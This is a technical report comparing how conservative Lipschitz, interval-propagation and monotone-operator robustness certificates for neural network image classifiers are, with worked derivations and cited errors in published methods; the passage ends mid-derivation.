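# How conservative neural network robustness certificates are: Lipschitz, interval and monotone-operator bounds compared

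## The margin, the exact robust radius and what a certificate proves

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker can change the output of many trained classifiers by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and an algorithm that searches for one an attack. When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which defences looked strong against known attacks and then failed against better-tuned ones.

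A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one network and one input, that no change to the input below a stated size alters the network's answer. Certificates that take little compute usually prove robustness only to changes smaller than the network can actually withstand, and this gap is the certificate's conservatism. For example, a network might withstand every change up to size 0.3 while its certificate covers changes only up to 0.1.

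This report compares three families of certificate. Lipschitz bounds limit how much a network can magnify a change in its input. Interval bounds give a lower and an upper limit for every neuron's value. Bounds from monotone-operator and contraction theory apply to networks whose hidden state solves an equation. All three give lower bounds on the same quantity, so they can be compared on one scale.

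### Margin and radius

Write F_k(x) for the score of class k at input x, and let i be the correct class. The margin is the correct score minus the highest of the others:

M(x) = F_i(x) − max over j ≠ i of F_j(x)

If the correct class scores 7.1 and its nearest rival 4.6, the margin is 2.5. A positive margin means the network classifies x correctly, but it doesn't show whether the network classifies nearby inputs correctly. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-56, an ordinary deep network, had a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of only about 0.07. A second network, built to have limited sensitivity, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

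Robustness therefore depends on the smallest margin anywhere in a ball of permitted perturbations around x. This is the worst-case margin:

m(ε) = min of M(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The prediction is robust at radius ε when m(ε) is positive. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) pose the verification problem in this form in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), who introduced the mixed monotone bound in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, mistakenly write a maximum instead of a minimum in the definition. Taken literally, this would make every correctly classified input count as robust at every radius, because the ball contains the unperturbed input and the maximum is therefore at least the ordinary margin. Their tests are sufficient conditions for the minimum to be positive, so the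 error does not affect their results.

m(ε) equals M(x) when ε is zero, and as ε grows the ball grows, so m(ε) can only fall or stay level. Ties aside, the ε at which m(ε) first reaches zero is the exact robust radius r(x), the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the radius as an infimum over perturbation sizes that permit an error. A misclassified input therefore has a radius of zero, which is convenient when averaging over a test set.

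### Certificates and soundness

A certificate is a computed lower bound on either the worst-case margin m(ε) at a chosen ε or the exact robust radius. A positive lower bound on m(ε) shows that the radius is at least ε, and a bisection search over ε finds the largest value that the method can certify.

A method is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not. A program that returns a radius of zero for every input is sound but useless, so a good method must also come close to the exact value without exceeding it. Even a tight certificate proves only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

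Proofs of soundness concern real numbers, but a certifier is a program that rounds, so its certificates can be wrong even if the proof is right. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method, while formally verifying a certifier. In one demonstration on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, the program certified 98.42% of the test images at a radius of 1.58, although too many of the images had adversarial examples within that radius for the figure to be correct. Published comparisons of tightness mostly assume that the arithmetic is correct, so when a certificate looks unusually tight, its code may deserve a check.

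### Why exact verification does not scale

Computing m(ε) exactly is hard because the network is nonlinear. Most of the networks in question use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If we know which neurons are active (positive), the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds the minimum quickly. But a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ activity patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

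In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a proof that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The original proof used an input that violates the property as the evidence to check, without showing that a real-valued input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange used the pattern of active neurons instead. They also corrected the part of the construction that forces inputs to behave like true-or-false variables, and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one layer and one output.

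Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a bad input exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The distinction has little practical effect, and exact verification is usually called NP-complete.

Exact verification is hard in the worst case, but exact verifiers succeed on some small networks. Katz and colleagues applied theirs to prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. For another, they showed that the exact robust radius was between 0.025 and 0.05. Later verifiers are much faster, but their running time still depends heavily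 on the network, and Salman and colleagues note that training can affect it.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. Approximation is also hard in general. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether the minimum output of a width-4 network with a single input is zero or lies above a stated positive threshold. An efficient lower bound that always came within a small fixed distance of the true minimum would answer that question, so unless P = NP, every efficient sound certificate must be loose on some networks. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast on average, so the hard cases are not limited to networks with delicately chosen weights.

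Practical certificates therefore relax the problem by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, such as a ball or a box, and minimising the margin over that set. The minimum over the larger set is never higher than the true minimum, so the certificate is sound. It is conservative because the minimum may occur at an output that no permitted input produces. Families of certificates differ in how they construct the larger set and in how much larger it is.

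### Certified accuracy and three measures of conservatism

Benchmarks usually report one number for a whole test set. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at ε. Exact robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that really are robust at ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that stays correct after a particular attack has done its best within the ball. For a sound method,

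certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

The left-hand inequality holds because every certified input is robust, and the right-hand one because no attack can succeed on a robust input. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy of 70% under attack, its exact robust accuracy lies between the two. Conservatism accounts for at most the ten-point gap, part of which may be due to a weak attack instead. For a single input, the exact radius likewise lies between the certified radius and the distance to any adversarial example.

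There are three natural ways to express how conservative a certificate is:

- the difference in worst-case margin, m(ε) minus the certified lower bound on it
- the ratio of the certified radius to the exact radius, which is 1 for a perfect certificate
- the gap in certified accuracy, meaning exact robust accuracy minus certified accuracy at a given ε

The three measures can disagree. The margin difference depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the difference by ten without changing any prediction or radius. It is therefore most useful for comparing several bounds on one network. The ratio does not depend on this scale, but it requires the exact radius for each input, which takes a lot of computation. The accuracy gap is the easiest to estimate and perhaps the easiest to misread, because it counts only the inputs for which the chosen ε falls between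 the certified and the exact radius.

Two invented networks make the point. Both classify every test input correctly, and within each network all inputs have the same radii.

| | Exact radius | Certified radius | Ratio | Accuracy gap at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy gap at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0 points | 100 points |
| Network B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0 points | 100 points |

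At ε = 0.1 both certificates look perfect, although the one for network A covers just over a third of the true radius. At ε = 0.2 both look worthless, although the one for network B is nearly exact. A low ratio of certified to true radius doesn't lower the benchmark figure as long as the certified radius exceeds the threshold, and networks can be trained to meet that condition. Brau and colleagues describe a loss function that stops rewarding a larger margin once an input comfortably exceeds the target, so that training focuses on other inputs.

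Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε removes the dependence on one threshold. The area between the exact and certified accuracy curves over all ε equals the average difference between the exact and certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as having radius zero. This area is 0.19 for network A and 0.02 for network B. Published results more often give accuracy at one to three values of ε.

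### Two ways to measure a perturbation

Every radius is measured in a particular norm. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ with d components is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any component. An ℓ2 ball limits the overall size of the perturbation, which the attacker can spread over the image or concentrate in a few pixels. An ℓ∞ ball applies the same limit to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once.

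The two norms satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. A change of ε in every component has Euclidean length √d · ε, so an ℓ2 ball must have that radius to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A certified ℓ2 radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. Conversely, a certified ℓ∞ radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r, but no larger.

For images, the factor √d is large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √d is 28. A CIFAR-10 image has three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 in all, so √d is about 55.4. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and papers state many radii in units of 1/255. A common ℓ2 benchmark on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 36/255. Dividing that by √d gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, which is less than one step in pixel value.

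Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives a conservative ℓ∞ certificate, and how far it understates the exact ℓ∞ radius depends on the network. Suppose the margin is a linear function of the input with weight vector w. The exact ℓ2 radius is then M(x)/‖w‖2 and the exact ℓ∞ radius is M(x)/‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights. If all weights have the same absolute value, the conversion gives the exact ℓ∞ radius. If only one pixel matters, the two radii are equal, and the conversion understates the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of √d. Jafarpour and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that ℓ2 measures are overly conservative for high-dimensional inputs with dense perturbations, those that alter many pixels at once. This is a fair warning about using an ℓ2 certificate against an ℓ∞ attacker, but it isn't evidence that ℓ2 certificates are loose against ℓ2 perturbations.

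### Equilibrium networks

Most classifiers pass the input through a stack of layers, each computed from the one before. An equilibrium network, also called an implicit or deep equilibrium network, has a single hidden state z that must satisfy an equation:

z = Φ(Wz + Ux + b), y = Cz + c

Here x is the input, y is the vector of scores, and W, U, C, b and c are learned weights. The function Φ applies an activation such as ReLU to each neuron separately. Since z appears on both sides, evaluating the network means solving for it, usually by iteration. One can think of the network as infinitely deep, with the same weights in every layer. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) lists advantages of this design, including lower memory use at comparable accuracy and fewer problems with vanishing or exploding gradients during training.

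Ordinary layered networks are a special case where W carries signals only from earlier layers to later ones. Exact verification is therefore at least as hard in the general case, and the definitions of margin, radius and certificate apply unchanged.

A new difficulty is that the equation may have no solution, or several. For example, the single-neuron equation z = max(0, 2z + x) has two solutions, z = 0 and z = 1, when x = −1, and none when x = 1. In both cases the network has no well-defined score, and therefore no margin. Designers avoid this by constraining W during training so that the equation has exactly one solution for every input. The same constraint limits how far that solution can move when x changes.

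## How Lipschitz and interval bounds are computed for layered networks

A layered network has no equation to solve, so its bounds are the easiest to derive. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation. The last layer turns the final hidden state into scores. With K hidden layers,

z_k = φ(W_k z_{k−1} + b_k) for k = 1, …, K, where z_0 = x, and F(x) = C z_K + c

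### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Any larger number satisfies the inequality too, so a certificate that uses an upper bound on the constant is still sound, only weaker. In the formulas below, L can be any such upper bound.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine L with the margin. Suppose the input moves by a Euclidean distance ε, which lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b. The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b. The Lipschitz condition limits the Euclidean length of the whole vector of score changes to Lε, so a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal Lε/√2, and it then equals √2·Lε. Every rival starts at least M(x) behind the correct class, so

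M(x′) ≥ M(x) − √2·L·ε

and the prediction cannot change as long as ε < M(x)/(√2·L). Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, reach the same radius by geometry: M(x)/√2 is the distance, in the space of scores, from F(x) to the nearest tie between the correct class and another.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the condition limits each score change separately. The correct score can fall by Lε while the rival rises by Lε, so the margin can shrink by 2Lε and the certified radius is M(x)/(2L). For a general ℓp norm, Brau and colleagues replace the factor 2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With a margin of 2.5 and L = 5, the radius is about 0.35 in ℓ2 and 0.25 in ℓ∞. These figures use the same L only for illustration, since a network generally has a different constant in each norm. The smaller factor in ℓ2 therefore doesn't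 make ℓ2 certificates stronger.

L alone does not measure robustness, because rescaling the scores changes L and the margin by the same factor.

The factor √2 assumes the worst about how the two scores move, namely that one falls exactly as much as the other rises. In many networks the scores of similar classes mostly rise and fall together. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give a second version that bounds each score difference directly. If C_i is row i of the last weight matrix, then

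F_i(x) − F_j(x) = (C_i − C_j) · z_K + c_i − c_j

Let L_h be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to the last hidden state. The difference then has a constant of at most ‖C_i − C_j‖₂·L_h, and the certified radius is

min over j ≠ i of (F_i(x) − F_j(x)) / (‖C_i − C_j‖₂ · L_h)

This radius is never smaller than the one from M(x)/(√2·L) with L = ‖C‖₂·L_h, because ‖C_i − C_j‖₂ is at most √2·‖C‖₂. It can be much larger. For two classes with rows (3, 1) and (3, 0), the matrix norm is about 4.30, so the bound √2·‖C‖₂ is about 6.09, while the difference of the rows is (0, 1), which has length 1. The radius is therefore about six times as large, because the shared weight of 3 moves both scores equally and cancels in the margin. The class with the second-highest score may not be the one that limits the radius, so the minimum has to be taken over all rival classes.

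### Multiplying the layer norms

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018. The simplest upper bound follows from composition: if one function magnifies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together magnify them by at most L₁·L₂. Biases cancel when we subtract two outputs, and ReLU never magnifies a difference, so only the weight matrices count:

L ≤ ‖C‖ · ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_1‖

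In ℓ2 the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. In ℓ∞ it is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues extend the rule to other building blocks. When a network adds two branches, their Lipschitz constants add, so a residual block, which outputs x + g(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W without a full matrix decomposition. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it, and repeats until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most. During training, one step per update is enough and adds about as much computation as one extra image in the batch. After training, the norm has to be computed only once. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a sound certificate must add an error term.

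The product bound ignores the direction in which each layer stretches its input. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged. Ten such pairs have a product bound of about a million and a true constant of 1. The gap is smaller in trained networks but still large. For a conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their product bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, which is a lower estimate of the true constant. After training that penalised the bound, the ratio was 1.42.

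The product rule works only if every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, the core of transformers, don't have one. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues bound all the layers jointly with a method called LipSDP. They replace each activation by a condition on how its output can change. For ReLU, and also for the smooth activation tanh, the slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If the value entering neuron i changes by Δv_i and its output by Δz_i, then

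Δz_i · (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer, Δv = W_1Δx, and the score change is Δy = CΔz. Give each neuron a weight λ_i ≥ 0 and look for the smallest ρ such that, for all vectors Δx and Δz,

‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λ_i Δz_i (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖²

The sum is never negative for changes that the network can actually produce, so dropping it leaves ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². This makes √ρ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δz, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality:

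| | Δx | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | −ρI | W_1ᵀT |
| Δz | T W_1 | −2T + CᵀC |

This block matrix must have no positive eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of the λ_i. The unknowns ρ and T enter linearly, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. Each additional layer adds a block to the matrix. Setting every λ_i to ‖C‖² satisfies the condition at the product bound, so LipSDP never gives a larger value than the product bound for this network.

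LipSDP accounts for the directions that the layers stretch, which the product bound ignores. But it treats the slopes of different neurons as independent and does not use the biases. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two neurons are never active together, but the slope conditions allow both to have slope 1 at once, so LipSDP returns 2, the same as the product bound.

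Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP's bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constant on networks trained on MNIST. They base this on the bounds being close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they take to be a lower bound on the true constant. The two-neuron example shows that this is not always so, since the norm there is 2 and the true constant is 1. However, LipSDP can never return a value below that norm, because the slope conditions always allow every slope to be 1. The comparison therefore shows that the MNIST bounds are close to the smallest value LipSDP could return, which may still be above the true constant.

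The original paper has a more serious error. It proposes three variants:

- LipSDP-Layer has one λ for each layer and is the cheapest.
- LipSDP-Neuron has one λ for each neuron, as above.
- LipSDP-Network adds conditions on pairs of neurons and is supposed to be the most accurate.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that LipSDP-Network is unsound. Its pairwise condition requires that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, the first neuron's output must rise at least as much as the second's. ReLU can violate this condition. If one neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1, the first input rises more, but its output stays at zero while the other output rises by 1. Pauli and colleagues also built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about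 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on this constant.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) supports LipSDP-Neuron by deriving it, for networks with one hidden layer, as the dual of another relaxation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still states LipSDP with the set of matrices from the incorrect lemma. Implementations of LipSDP should allow only diagonal T, and published values from LipSDP-Network are not certificates.

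LipSDP also requires a lot of computation. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. They handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a deep network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, but this brings back the product bound's looseness at every split. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP and its faster successors as still scaling much worse than multiplying norms.

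Two other methods suit smaller networks or cases where an estimate is enough. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the mixed-integer method LipMIP computes the Lipschitz constant exactly for ReLU networks on a bounded set of inputs, but takes much more computation. CLEVER estimates the constant from sampled gradients and scales well, but its estimate can be too low, so it can't certify robustness.

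### Constants valid near one input

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for all inputs, including ones that resemble no real image, but a certificate at x needs only a constant that holds in a ball around x, where many neurons keep the same state.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute such a local constant by narrowing the slope conditions of LipSDP. Their algorithm treats one layer at a time:

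1. Compute the value entering each neuron at the centre of the ball.
2. Bound how far that value can move within the ball, using the Lipschitz constant of the layers up to that neuron times the ball's radius R. This gives an interval for the neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation on the interval. A ReLU whose interval lies above zero has slope exactly 1, one whose interval lies below zero has slope 0, and one whose interval contains zero keeps the full range from 0 to 1.
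4. Solve a small semidefinite program for the layer, or use a looser closed formula, and pass the result to the next layer as a matrix.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never make the bound worse. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, because no step involves the whole network. When the ball is so small that no ReLU changes state, the network is linear inside it, and the local Lipschitz constant is the norm of the gradient matrix at x. In their experiments, the bounds approached this value as the ball shrank. The paper's formula for the upper limit on the slope of tanh is correct only when the interval does not contain zero; otherwise the limit must be 1, the slope of tanh at zero.

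A local Lipschitz constant holds only inside the ball it was computed for. If L_R is the constant for the ball of radius R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and M(x)/(√2·L_R). A small R limits the certified radius, while a large R lets more neurons change state and raises L_R, so the best R must be searched for separately for each input. The method still ignores which neurons can change state together and applies the same magnification factor to every direction in the ball.

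### Layers built to have constant 1

A designer can fix L before training instead of estimating it afterwards. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, and the ℓ2 certificate is M(x)/√2. Brau and colleagues distinguish constructions by how strictly they enforce this limit. A penalty added to the training loss only pushes the weights towards the limit, while a parameterisation enforces it exactly by computing each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose output always has norm at most 1.

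The simplest formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm. This sets the largest singular value to 1 but may leave the others far smaller, so after many layers most directions have shrunk to almost nothing. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter introduced for this purpose, produces them. Take any square matrix θ of free parameters, set A = θ − θᵀ, and compute

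Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. It follows that vᵀAv = 0 for every vector v. If (I + A)v were zero, then vᵀ(I + A)v = ‖v‖² would be zero as well, so I + A always has an inverse. Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, which gives

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I

since I + A and I − A commute. In two dimensions, an A with 0.5 in the upper right corner and −0.5 in the lower left gives a Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Training changes θ by ordinary gradient descent, and Q remains orthogonal after every update.

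A convolutional layer's full matrix is too large to invert, but because the layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, a Fourier transform can split it into one small matrix for each spatial frequency. The Cayley transform is then applied to each matrix separately. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau and colleagues, sets out the computational requirements of this and six other constructions. For an image of s by s pixels with c channels, the inversions take on the order of s²c³ operations in every training step. A trained network can store the results, so classifying an image takes about as much computation as usual. AOL, a construction that needs less computation, rescales each column of the weight matrix by a simple estimate instead of inverting anything. The estimate guarantees a norm of at most 1, but the actual norm may be lower, which leaves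 some of the permitted sensitivity unused.

The ReLU activation sets negative values to zero and so loses part of the signal. Prach and colleagues instead use MaxMin, which takes the values in pairs and outputs the larger of each pair, then the smaller. Because MaxMin only reorders the values, it does not shorten the vector.

Fixing L at 1 avoids having to estimate it, but the certificate can still be loose. Brau and colleagues explain this for a two-class classifier with a single score that is zero on the decision boundary. If L is 1, the score is at most the distance to the boundary. It equals that distance only if it changes at the full permitted rate all the way there. Wherever it changes more slowly, the certificate understates the radius. The constraint also excludes many functions that an ordinary network could learn, which lowers accuracy on benchmarks.

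### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a box of permitted inputs, such as the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each box by its centre μ and half-width r, vectors with one entry per neuron. For this ball, μ = x and every entry of r is ε.

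A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the box as follows:

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why it appears, write input j as μ_j + s_j r_j, with s_j between −1 and 1. Output i is then its central value plus the sum over j of W_ij s_j r_j. This sum is largest when each s_j is 1 or −1, matching the sign of W_ij, and it then equals the sum of |W_ij| r_j.

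ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output:

lower limit = max(0, μ − r), upper limit = max(0, μ + r)

The next layer again needs a centre and a half-width, which are half the sum and half the difference of the limits. For example, a neuron with centre 1 and half-width 3 ranges from −2 to 4. After ReLU it ranges from 0 to 4, so its new centre and half-width are both 2. ReLU leaves a wholly positive range unchanged and reduces a wholly negative one to zero.

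If the perturbations form an ℓ2 ball instead, the half-width of each first-layer neuron's interval is ε times the Euclidean length of its row of weights. Later layers use boxes as before.

Both steps are exact for each neuron taken separately, given the box they start from. The bounds become loose because IBP then treats the neurons as independent. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Both results range from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds them, it gets twice the first input, which also ranges from −2 to 2. But IBP keeps only the two ranges, so it gives −4 to 4. Reaching either −4 or 4 would require the second input to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

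*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for networks without activations. For two layers, the tightest possible box around the outputs has half-width |W_2W_1|r, whereas IBP returns |W_2||W_1|r. IBP's box can be looser because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. The paper also gives a small two-class ReLU network where this looseness prevents certification. The wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the correct one over the whole input box, so the prediction is robust. IBP shows only that the wrong score is at most 0.6 above the correct one, so it does not certify the input.

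### Bounding the score difference in the last layer

The most direct way to finish is to compute a range for every score and check that the lower limit of the correct score exceeds the upper limit of every other. This repeats the same mistake in the last layer, because it lets the last hidden state take one value for the correct score and a different value for its rival. Gowal and colleagues avoid the problem by folding the last layer into the score difference. With μ and r now describing the last hidden layer, the difference between the correct class i and a rival j is at least

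(C_i − C_j)·μ + c_i − c_j − |C_i − C_j|·r

The smallest of these values over all rivals is a lower bound on the worst-case margin m(ε). Bounding the scores separately gives the same expression with |C_i| + |C_j| in place of |C_i − C_j|. Since |p − q| ≤ |p| + |q| for any two numbers, folding never gives a worse bound.

The improvement comes from neurons whose weights for the two classes have the same sign. If a neuron has weights 3 and 2.9, separate bounds subtract 5.9 times its half-width from the margin, while the folded bound subtracts only 0.1 times the half-width. If the weights have opposite signs, the neuron contributes the same amount to both bounds. The same cancellation improved the Lipschitz certificate. In both cases it applies only to the last layer, so the losses in earlier layers remain.

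### CROWN

Linear relaxation methods keep some of the relations between neurons that intervals discard. The best known is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It bounds every neuron from above and below by linear functions of the previous layer instead of constants. A ReLU whose input t ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 lies below the line u(t − l)/(u − l) and above a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A ReLU that cannot change state is already linear on its range and needs no relaxation. CROWN works back from a score difference to the input, replacing each layer's neurons with their linear bounds. This gives a linear function a·x′ + d that never exceeds the score difference. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is a·x + d − ε‖a‖₁. Because CROWN multiplies the weights together before taking absolute values, it finds the correct range of −2 to 2 in the sum-and-difference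 example. It still loses precision at every ReLU that can change state, because a straight line can't follow the ReLU's corner. The lines also depend on l and u, so CROWN first needs limits for every hidden neuron. Computing these limits in the same way requires a backward pass from each layer, so the total number of layers traversed grows roughly with the square of the depth. A common compromise takes the limits from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final scores.

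### Cost

| Method | Work once per network | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Power iteration on each layer | One forward pass |
| LipSDP | One large semidefinite program | One forward pass |
| Layers with constant 1 | Compute and store the constrained weights | One forward pass |
| Local constant | None | One forward pass and one small problem per layer, for each ball size R |
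| IBP | None | About two forward passes for each ε |
| CROWN | None | One backward pass from every layer, for each ε |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as two forward passes, where a forward pass is the computation that classifies one input. At each layer, IBP multiplies the interval's centre by the weight matrix W and its half-width by |W|. Working with the lower and upper limits directly would take four matrix products per layer.

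A global Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for any input once its margin is known. A run of IBP or CROWN only determines whether the method can certify a given ε. Finding the largest ε that IBP can certify therefore requires a search, and ten steps of bisection take about 20 forward passes per input.

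## How monotone-operator bounds are computed for equilibrium networks

In a layered network, a change in the input passes through each weight matrix once, so the product of the matrices' norms bounds its effect on the output. In an equilibrium network, the hidden state z solves z = Φ(Wz + Ux + b) and the scores are y = Cz + c, so a change in the input x passes through W repeatedly. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, 2021) points out that existing Lipschitz bounds weaken substantially with depth, which makes it unclear how to apply them to a network that is in effect infinitely deep.

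The simplest solution is to keep the norm of W below 1. Activations with slopes between 0 and 1 never magnify a difference, so if the input changes by Δx and the hidden state by Δz, then

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖Δz‖ + ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖

Solving for ‖Δz‖ and multiplying by ‖C‖ gives the Lipschitz bound ‖U‖‖C‖/(1 − ‖W‖). Jafarpour and colleagues attribute the ℓ∞ version to El Ghaoui and colleagues. The factor 1/(1 − ‖W‖) is the sum of the series 1 + ‖W‖ + ‖W‖² + …, where the term ‖W‖ᵏ corresponds to k passes through W.

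Some recent designs still limit an ordinary Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) modifies every operation in an existing equilibrium network to limit the Lipschitz constant of the hidden-state update. The paper ignores how the input enters the update, because that does not affect this constant. A robustness certificate also needs the update's sensitivity to the input, which is ‖U‖ in the formula above.

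The condition ‖W‖ < 1 rules out many networks whose output is well defined. For example, the single-neuron equation z = max(0, −5z + x) has exactly one solution for every x (x/6 if x is positive and 0 otherwise), even though its weight has norm 5. The neuron damps its own changes because the weight is negative, but the norm is the same for either sign. Monotone-operator theory provides conditions that take the sign into account.

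### Strong monotonicity and the ℓ2 bound

A map F is a monotone operator if the inner product of F(a) − F(b) with a − b is never negative. Geometrically, F never turns the difference between two points by more than 90 degrees. F is strongly monotone with modulus m > 0 if the inner product is always at least m‖a − b‖². Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, require this of the map that takes z to (I − W)z:

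vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v

Since vᵀWv equals vᵀWᵀv, the condition depends only on the symmetric part of W. It holds exactly when (W + Wᵀ)/2 has no eigenvalue above 1 − m. (The paper's appendix drops a factor of 2 when it states strong monotonicity for linear maps, but the main text has it right.)

The ℓ2 bound follows in a few lines from LipSDP's slope condition, Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0, where v = Wz + Ux + b is the vector of values entering the neurons. Summing over the neurons and inserting Δv = WΔz + UΔx gives

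Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx

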